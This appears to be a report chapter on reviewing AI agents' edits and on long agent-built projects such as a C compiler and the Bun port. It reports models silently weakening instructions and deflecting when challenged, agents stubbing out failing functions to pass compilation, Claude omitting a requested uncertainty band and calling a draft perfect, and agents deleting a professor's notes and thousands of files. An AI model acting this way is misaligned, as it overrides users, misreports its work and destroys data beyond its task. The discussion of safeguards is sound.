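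An interface can make review easier by showing each edit separately. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) introduced InkSync, an early editor that showed a model's suggestions as edits the software could carry out, so the user could see exactly what each would change. InkSync also warned the user when a suggestion risked introducing a factual error, helped her verify the suggestion, and recorded which text came from the model so that someone could audit it later. Two usability studies with outreach e-mails supported the approach.

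An e-mail is short enough to review one suggestion at a time, but an officer who has to approve 60 suggestions in a long report may stop reading after the first 20. Later systems shift some of the reviewing to the agent. In StagedWorkspace, for instance, agents scored somewhat higher when they saw a diff of their changes before submitting them. The officer can then focus on the sentences whose meaning changed, while programs handle rows and numbers.

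### Drafts that soften the instruction

An edit can be in the right place and still contain a silent error. Suppose the officer types, "State that we delete a closed account's logs after seven days, with no exceptions." The agent writes, "We normally delete a closed account's logs after seven days." The word "normally" allows exceptions, which the officer ruled out, but the diff stays within the right paragraph, the headings and numbers are correct, and all the tests pass.

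*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, December 2026) measured how often models silently override an instruction, meaning they weaken or alter it without saying so. The study gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business requests from 12 areas, such as writing a personnel policy or negotiated payment terms. A model could disagree, but it had to keep its suggestions separate from the draft.

| Model | Silent overrides |
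|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| Average of all 13 models other than Claude | 5.8% |

The gap was widest in sensitive subjects. On legal requests, the two Claude models overrode the instruction in 70.8% of cases, compared with 19.9% for the other models. In both healthcare operations and finance, the Claude models did so in 65.4% of cases, compared with about 6% for the others. Each area had only 12 or 13 requests, so a few different answers would change these percentages a lot.

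AlShikh then challenged Claude about 65 of the overrides over four turns. Claude admitted to substituting its own judgement in 75.4% of them, and in 20.0% it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. The admissions are weak evidence about motive, because a model under pressure may accept a false accusation. They suggest that asking is worthwhile, but it would have left a fifth of the overrides in place.

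The study's only author co-founded Writer, which sells its own language models to businesses and so competes with Anthropic. This conflict of interest is a reason to want a replication, but not to dismiss a gap this large. Each model answered each request once. The rates above count missing answers as containing no override, and excluding those answers raises the rates to 46.3% for Opus 5.5 and 35.8% for Fable 5.2. Whether a phrase weakens an instruction or only words it carefully is partly a matter of opinion, but if the same standard applies to every model, this affects the absolute rates more than the ranking. Many of the requests also leave more room for softening than a request to change one number does.

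A model that tells users when they are wrong may still not be open about its own changes. In the test of agents' reports described above, users insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never went along without mentioning the contradiction. Codex went along without mentioning it in all six replies, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did the same in three of six with Google's harness and in all six with OpenCode. The Claude models in this test are slightly older than the ones AlShikh tested, so the comparison isn't exact.

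Telling the model to follow instructions exactly may not be enough. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gives two examples in which models had explicit instructions to report only what a document stated. In both, the model wrote the opposite of what the document claimed, with no disclaimer.

A more dependable check is to compare the draft with the officer's exact words. She or a reviewing model finds where the draft carries out each phrase of the instruction, then looks for conditions in the draft that the instruction didn't contain. Here, the check would show that the draft left out "no exceptions" and added "normally". It is slow for a whole policy but quick for one edit, and it only works if somebody kept the instruction.

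### Finding the edit that caused the error

When an error turns up late, the project's history can show where it came from. This works best if every complete change has its own commit, with the request in the commit message. Kim and colleagues studied failed repairs in which some agents had written a nearly correct fix and later spoiled it. A commit after each version would have kept the nearly correct one.

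Suppose an agent has made 100 commits, and the officer discovers that C-164 is missing. Checking all 100 versions would be tedious, so Git offers bisection, which tests the middle version and discards the half that can't contain the culprit. If commit 37 dropped the row, the search goes like this:

1. Version 50 has no C-164, so the row disappeared in one of the first 50 commits.
2. Version 25 has it, which leaves commits 26 to 50.
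3. Version 37 doesn't have it, which leaves 26 to 37.
4. Versions 31, 34, 35 and 36 all have it, so commit 37 removed it.

That takes seven tests. Searching n commits takes about log₂ n tests, so 1,000 commits need only ten. Git can automate the search if it has a command that distinguishes good versions from bad ones. Here, the command only has to check for "C-164".

Bisection assumes that an error persists once introduced. If one commit dropped the row, another restored it and a third dropped it again, the search will find one of the two commits that dropped it, but not necessarily the first. Bisection also can't narrow the error down further than a single commit, so if the agent saved a whole day's work in one commit, the search can't identify which of that day's edits caused the error.

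For prose, it is often easier to search for the lost wording. If the officer knows that the policy once contained "if a court orders it", she can use Git to find the commit that removed those words. If she doesn't know the old wording and only feels that the policy has become vaguer, she can bisect by reading seven versions instead of 100. Git can store Word files, but it can't show a readable diff of them unless a program first extracts the text.

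### Undoing it without losing later work

The simplest way to undo commit 37 is to restore the table as it was in version 36. This would also discard every later change to the table, including a fee correction that the officer made by hand in commit 60.

Git's revert command avoids that by making a new commit that reverses only commit 37. It does a three-way merge of the current file and the version before commit 37, using the version after commit 37 as the base. C-164 is missing from the base and the current file but present in the version before commit 37, so the merge restores it. The officer's fee differs from the base only in the current file, so the merge keeps it. If she had also edited a line that commit 37 changed, Git would report a conflict and let her decide.

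Reverting commit 37 restores the row, but it also sets C-117 back from 45 days to 30, because the same commit made that change. The officer has to either reapply the change or reverse only the part of the commit that removed the row. The more unrelated changes a commit contains, the more of this work the officer has to do. A revert also doesn't correct anything based on the error, such as the total in the annual report, so the officer has to search for dependent passages after restoring the row, as with any other edit.

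Many harnesses also take automatic snapshots, called checkpoints. Bui's OpenDev keeps a log of file operations for this purpose. Checkpoints make it easy to undo the last request, but a log that covers only the harness's own editing tools would miss files that the agent changed through a shell command. Restoring files mid-session also makes the model's earlier observations of them out of date, so the officer should restore the conversation too or tell the model to reread the files.

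If the agent works on its own branch, the officer can avoid much of this trouble by discarding the branch when a check fails. But a branch doesn't restrict what the agent's commands can reach.

### The professor's lecture notes

In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. He later recovered the files through Dropbox and published the story as a warning.

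Claude told Baude about this error, so it wasn't silent. Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the message. In it, Claude named the lost files, said it hadn't restored them, and asked whether Baude could get them back from Dropbox or wanted Claude to try. Claude had also found one wrong page reference but hadn't corrected the notes. Without the message, counting the files in the folder would have revealed the loss immediately, but Baude might not have looked until he needed the syllabus.

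Baude had an embarrassing lunch break but, without the backup, would have lost a year of work. A synchronised folder alone isn't enough, because the service copies deletions to every device as well as edits. The files survived because Dropbox also keeps old versions for a time.

Requiring approval for deletions could have prevented the loss. Renumbering pages doesn't require deleting anything, so a request to delete a file with "FINAL syllabus" in its name would have immediately looked wrong. Since Baude was away, the agent would have had to wait for him. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, notes that nobody has disclosed which model or interface Baude used, so it isn't clear whether an approval setting was available or switched off.

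Bui's OpenDev shows how a harness can do this. It has three approval levels, from manual to automatic, and rules that recognise dangerous commands. Users can also add a script that runs before each tool call and can block it. Asking about every action would train people to click "yes", so it is better to ask only about deletions and other steps that are hard to reverse. The rules can miss some deletions, though, because an agent can also delete files from inside a Python program. Cross recommends giving the agent write access only to the files it needs, and having the operating system enforce the limit. If the agent had had access only to a copy of the old notes, it couldn't have changed the syllabus.

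In a September case recounted in InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026), a developer says he told Claude Code to work on a test copy and leave the originals alone. But 614 Windows folders in the copy were links to his working files. While cleaning up, the agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 of those files in under two minutes. It also deleted the file contents stored in his Git history, so Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore what was in them. Nobody has independently verified the account, but Git does normally keep a project's history in a folder on the same disk as the files, so one mistake can delete both.

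Version control therefore protects against a bad edit but not against an agent that can delete the history. The example company would need to copy the history to another machine after every commit, using an account that lets the agent add versions but not remove them.

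## How large projects have been kept together in practice

Most experiments test one part of the job, such as finding the right files or merging two edits, but a long project needs every part to work at once. Since late 2025, AI companies and individual authors have published accounts of projects in which agents worked for days or months on a single codebase or, in a few cases, a paper or book.

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. Ryan Lopopolo's *Harness Engineering*, which has the same title as the study of eleven coding agents mentioned earlier, describes how his team at OpenAI built a software product in which agents wrote every line. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that agents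 at Cursor built a web browser called FastRender. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) explains how he used agents to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which meant rewriting it while keeping its behaviour the same. In *Vibe physics* (2026), the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude through a research paper without touching a file himself.

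Lin gave the peak number of agents on the browser project in an interview, which Simon Willison summarises in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). *The Vibe Physics Human Moat*, a commentary on Schwartz's essay, gives the number of sessions behind the paper.

| Project | Size | Duration | Main model | Agents or sessions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 100,000 lines | 2 weeks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 agents, nearly 2,000 sessions | Just under $20,000 |
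| OpenAI product | About 1 million lines | 5 months | GPT-5 at the start | Not stated; 3 engineers, later 7 | Not stated |
| Browser | Over 1 million lines | 1 week for the longest run | GPT-5.2 | About 2,000 agents at peak | Trillions of tokens |
| Bun port | 535,496 lines of Zig | 11 days | Claude Fable 5, before its release | About 64 agents | About $165,000 |
| Physics paper | One paper, over 110 drafts | 2 weeks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 270 sessions | 36 million tokens |

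Most of what the agents wrote is not in the finished work. The compiler's agents output 140 million tokens, while the compiler itself has about 1 million, at the earlier estimate of 10 tokens a line. That is a ratio of about 140 to 1. For the Bun port, which added about a million lines, the ratio was about 70 to 1. The rest of the output was reasoning, commands and code that agents later replaced.

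### Records in the project folder

Carlini started each agent in a fresh container with no memory of earlier work. He told the agents to maintain detailed README and progress files, and agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches.

At OpenAI, Lopopolo's team first tried one big AGENTS.md file. It took up space that the task needed, people stopped maintaining it, and agents couldn't tell which rules still applied. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that lists where to find everything else. The details are in a `docs` folder, which holds specifications, design documents, and plans with logs of progress and decisions. Decisions engineers reached in chat had to go there too. Automated checks confirm that the documents are current and link to one another, and an agent regularly looks for documentation that no longer matches the code and proposes corrections.

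Cursor's agents passed on information in handoff notes. Lin's later account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains that an agent finishing a task reported what it had done, along with its concerns, discoveries and departures from the plan. Agents also kept a scratchpad, which they were told to rewrite often instead of adding to the end. The system still needed occasional fresh starts to counter drift.

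For the Bun port, Sumner and Claude spent about three hours discussing how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide that every later agent followed. Agents also prepared a table showing how long the program needs each piece of stored data, information that Rust requires programmers to state and Zig doesn't.

The port didn't need a progress file. Anthropic (2026), drawing on this project and another, recommends that a script count a file as translated if the new version exists on disk. The to-do list then consists of the untranslated files, compiler errors and failed tests. The script rebuilds this list from the files each time, so agents don't have to remember to update it. The list doesn't record the reasons for decisions, though, so the port still needed its own guide.

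### Dividing the work

Each of Carlini's agents claimed a task by creating a text file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted the first file and the other agent had to choose another task. The agents had no manager. This arrangement worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one.

This approach stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, a single huge task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A script compiled a random selection of Linux's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the result worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If it failed, the script moved some of the new compiler's files to GCC and tried again until it had narrowed down the cause. Different agents could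 then work on bugs in different files.

At Cursor, agents of equal rank first chose their own tasks and recorded them in a single shared file, which they had to lock before editing. They held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents accomplished about as much as two or three. Lin then removed the lock and had the system reject any update made from an old version of the file. This was more robust, but the agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took on the difficult parts. Carlini's agents may have avoided some of this trouble because they recorded each claimed task in a separate file, although he also used fewer agents and a different model.

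Cursor eventually settled on a hierarchy of agents. A planner manages the whole project and hands parts of it to other planners, but writes no code. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the codebase, without communicating with other workers. Lin had also tried an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Most commits had no merge conflicts, which Lin attributes to planners assigning tasks that didn't overlap.

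Sumner divided the translation of Bun by file, since there were 1,448 files. About two minutes into the first full run, one agent ran a Git command that sets aside all uncommitted work in a folder, and another ran one that discards it. The agents shared that folder, so the commands affected every agent's files. Giving each agent its own worktree would have filled the disk, so Sumner split the agents into four worktrees, with 16 agents in each, and banned every Git command except those that commit a specific file.

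### Deciding what to let through

Bun already had a large test suite, written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, the suite makes nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port only after all the tests passed on six platforms, and he confirmed that none had been skipped.

Two reviewing agents also examined each change. They saw only the diff, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code used a library to schedule a connection to close later, but immediately freed the memory the library needed to close it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed the mistake.

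Agents also found ways to satisfy an instruction without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to make everything compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with empty ones. They began writing long comments to justify workarounds, too. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

Carlini spent most of his effort on tests. The full suite was slow, so agents could run a random 1% or 10% of it. Each agent's sample stayed the same between runs so that the agent could recognise a regression, while other agents ran different samples that covered the rest of the suite. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to block commits that broke existing features.

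The other two teams were more lenient. When Lin required every commit to be completely correct, one typo could halt the system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in one another's way. He dropped the rule and says the number of errors then stayed small and stable, but he gives no figure. He suggests having an agent tidy up a separate branch before each release.

OpenAI's team also lets most changes through quickly, because it expects correcting mistakes later to take less time than waiting. People may review changes but don't have to. The project produced a million lines of code in 1,500 pull requests, at a rate of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, so each engineer would have to read at least 2,300 lines a day to review everything. The team does enforce the program's structure. Each part has fixed layers, and automatic checks reject code that connects layers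 in a forbidden way. The error message includes instructions for the agent to correct the problem.

All four projects allowed broken code for a while. Sumner's agents translated all of Bun before anyone tried to compile the translated code. The Bun port was safer than the browser because nothing reached the main version until the full test suite passed.

A project without a usable test suite can build a substitute. Anthropic describes how Mike Krieger ported a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript. Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results. Krieger ran the whole port three times, improving the rules after each attempt and keeping only the last result. Anthropic also recommends running the checks on deliberately broken code to make sure they fail.

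Reviewing agents also need testing. In another Anthropic post, on building complete applications, an engineer found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. It was easier to make a separate evaluator critical, but at first it would find a real problem, dismiss it as minor and approve the work. The engineer had to compare its judgements with his or her own and rewrite its instructions several times.

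### What broke anyway

The Bun port introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line checked an assumption while the program was running and also added a file to a list. Zig always ran the whole line, but the Rust version left it out of released builds, so the file was never added in those builds, though the builds that developers used for testing still worked.

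Another regression came from postponed work that was forgotten. An agent had set the size of a storage block to 64 instead of 2,048 and noted in a comment that this was a stand-in until the next phase, but nobody replaced it. The number of long filenames that Bun could handle fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects exceeded the new limit.

Carlini's compiler can build Linux and many other programs, but he couldn't improve it much further. New features and fixes kept breaking existing features. The agents never got the compiler to produce compact enough code for one early step in booting Linux on ordinary PCs, so it calls GCC for that step.

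In the browser project, one agent switched JavaScript off while others were still working on it. Another added an existing JavaScript engine so that it could continue its own task, and planned to remove the engine later. Willison compares this to an engineer who gets tired of waiting for another team. Lin blames his instructions, which asked for a browser built from scratch but didn't say which outside code was allowed. The first version's structure was also unsuitable for a full browser.

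OpenAI's agents copied patterns already in the codebase, including bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up. They then wrote down rules, such as using shared code instead of writing a new version, and had agents regularly look for violations and propose small corrections. Most of these corrections take less than a minute to review.

### Which practices recur

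| | C compiler | OpenAI product | Browser | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Progress files, READMEs | Specifications, plans, decision logs | Scratchpads, handoff notes | Porting guide, the old code |
| Division of work | Agents claimed tasks | Engineers assigned tasks | Planners assigned tasks | By file, then by error |
| Working copies | One per agent | One per change | One per worker | Four, each with 16 agents |
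| Main check | Test suites, comparison with GCC | Structural rules, agent reviewers | Compiler, web standards, screenshots | Existing tests, two agent reviewers |
| Cleaning up | An agent merged duplicate code | Regular small corrections | Workers fixed errors as they arose | Separate passes near the end |
| People's main job | Writing tests | Setting goals and rules | Writing instructions | Writing rules and watching for patterns |

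All four projects kept their records in files, used Git and gave agents a way to check their work without asking a person. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani lists similar elements, including task lists, progress files and quality checks, and says a basic version takes only an evening to build.

In every project, people also responded to repeated mistakes by changing the process and letting agents redo the work. Carlini added tests, Lin rewrote instructions between runs, Lopopolo's team turned review comments into automatic rules, and Sumner edited the instructions for his agents. This is efficient when a mistake occurs in hundreds of files, but a single wrong sentence in a privacy policy is quicker to correct directly.

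The projects differed in how much they coordinated their agents. Carlini ran 16 agents without a manager, and their long list of failing tests left little for one to do. Cursor had 2,000 agents working on a browser, which needed several levels of managers to decide what came next.

### A paper and several books

Long texts rarely come with a test suite, so the main check on the physics paper was Schwartz himself. Claude worked through 102 tasks in seven stages, produced a complete draft by the third day, and told him it was perfect. He had asked for a graph with a band showing three kinds of uncertainty. Claude decided one was too large and left it out, then smoothed the curve. The graph looked great, and only someone who knew how to calculate it would have noticed the changes. Schwartz concluded that he would have to check every step.

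He spent 50 to 60 hours on the paper, according to *The Vibe Physics Human Moat*. He also used GPT-5.2 to check Claude's work and obtain some of the results, according to Karthik Duraisamy (2026).

*Writing a ~68,000-Word Book with Agent Fleets* describes how Daniel Meppiel used AI agents to write a technical handbook of 15 chapters. He gave the agents more than 50 assignments in four waves, followed by two passes to make the chapters fit together. The agents had eleven roles, including three he added partway through after noticing gaps. He overruled the agents on one question even though they all agreed.

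Meppiel says that no single agent could hold the whole manuscript. That was probably a limit of the tools he used, because 68,000 words are about 90,000 tokens, which fit easily in a one-million-token context window. A current model could read the entire book in one of those final passes, though it might still miss contradictions between distant chapters.

Such contradictions are easy for people to miss too. *Launch Day* describes how Claude Code checked a book about sleep that its author had already read several times. It extracted 746 factual claims from 33 files, compared them and flagged 38 possible problems. Eighteen were real, and three of those were critical, including conflicting advice in different chapters about when to drink alcohol. More than half of the warnings were false, but reviewing 38 warnings before a book goes to print doesn't take long. It is not known how many contradictions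 Claude Code missed.

Regenerating a book for each edition makes consistency much harder. In *What I learned building an AI book publisher*, Edward Benson (2026) found that small changes to the tone of voice could add or remove whole chapters of a cookbook. Each book involves thousands of automatic decisions, and changing one instruction can alter many of them. An agent that edits the existing text at least starts with the same chapters.

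### What outsiders found

Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language and the LLVM compiler project, reviewed the code of Carlini's compiler. Willison quotes him in *The Claude C Compiler* as calling it "a competent textbook implementation", like a strong undergraduate team's work. Carlini similarly considers the code reasonable but far below an expert's standard.

Willison watched the browser load GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN. The pages were usable but slow to appear, and JavaScript was off. He doesn't consider it ready for everyday use, and Lin never intended it to be.

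The Bun port has received the most criticism. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), Zig's creator asks why anyone should trust the test suite with a million lines of new code when it hadn't caught the bugs in the old code. He has a stake in this, since Bun was one of Zig's best-known users and its company had donated $60,000 a year to the foundation behind the language. His question is still a good one, because the 19 regressions show that code could pass every test and be wrong.

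But the tests only needed to show that the new version behaved like the old one, which is easier than finding every bug. They did this well enough for Claude Code to switch to the new version in June, and few users noticed. Rust's compiler also rejects many of the memory errors that the old tests missed, except in the roughly 4% of the code that is exempt from its checks. Kelley's description of the code as unreviewed is only partly fair, because agents reviewed all of it and Sumner read much of it, though no person read every line.

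They also disagree about some facts. Sumner writes that his team tested the old version around the clock with random inputs, while Kelley says the team told him it did no such testing. Kelley also argues that the gains in speed and some of the reduction in size were possible in Zig. If he is right, those improvements are not evidence for the port itself.

Another programmer, Jiacai Liu (2026), expects the port to work well in the short term but sees structural risks later. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, warns that to do the same, others would need a motivated engineer who knows the codebase, very strong tests and a large budget, a combination few projects have.

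OpenAI's product is an internal beta, so outsiders can examine little besides Lopopolo's post. A commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, argues that a harness can only partly replace developers' experience and should direct their attention to where it matters most.

### Why these accounts are weak evidence

The people who ran these projects chose to write about them, and most work for companies that sell the models or tools. Anthropic, for instance, has owned Bun since December 2025. Teams whose projects failed have much less reason to publish. These reports therefore show that such projects are possible, but not how often similar attempts fail.

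They also have no comparison group, because nobody did the same work both with and without AI. Lopopolo estimates that his product took a tenth of the usual time, Sumner that three engineers would have needed a year for the port, and Schwartz that his paper would have taken him three to five months without AI. All three know their fields well, but people who have just finished a project quickly may overestimate how long it would have taken otherwise.

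Size is a poor measure of success, especially since agents tend to duplicate code. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* also lists a Windows 7 emulator with 1.2 million lines of code and a copy of Excel with 1.6 million. It gives the number of commits for each but does not report how well either program works.

Each team used many practices together, so it is hard to tell which ones helped. The engineer in Anthropic's post on building applications came closest to testing this. A single agent and a group of agents that included a planner and an evaluator each built a program for making video games. In the single agent's version, the game didn't respond to the controls. The group's version was playable, but cost more than 20 times as much. The engineer tried each method only once, and the same engineer built the group and judged the results.

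That engineer then removed parts of the harness one at a time. Sonnet 4.5 had needed regular restarts because it rushed to finish when its context seemed nearly full, but Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this. Opus 4.6 no longer needed its work divided into short stages. The evaluator remained useful only for the hardest parts. The projects in the table used models from mid-2025 to mid-2026, so some of their arrangements may already be unnecessary.

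Most of the codebases also had an unusually clear standard of correctness. The compiler's agents could compare their results with GCC's, the browser's agents had published web standards, and the Bun port had the old program. A company changing its own product has no finished version to compare with. OpenAI's project is the closest to that situation, but its report contains no bug counts or measurements of how hard the code has become to change. Lopopolo says his team doesn't yet know whether a codebase like this will stay coherent over several years.
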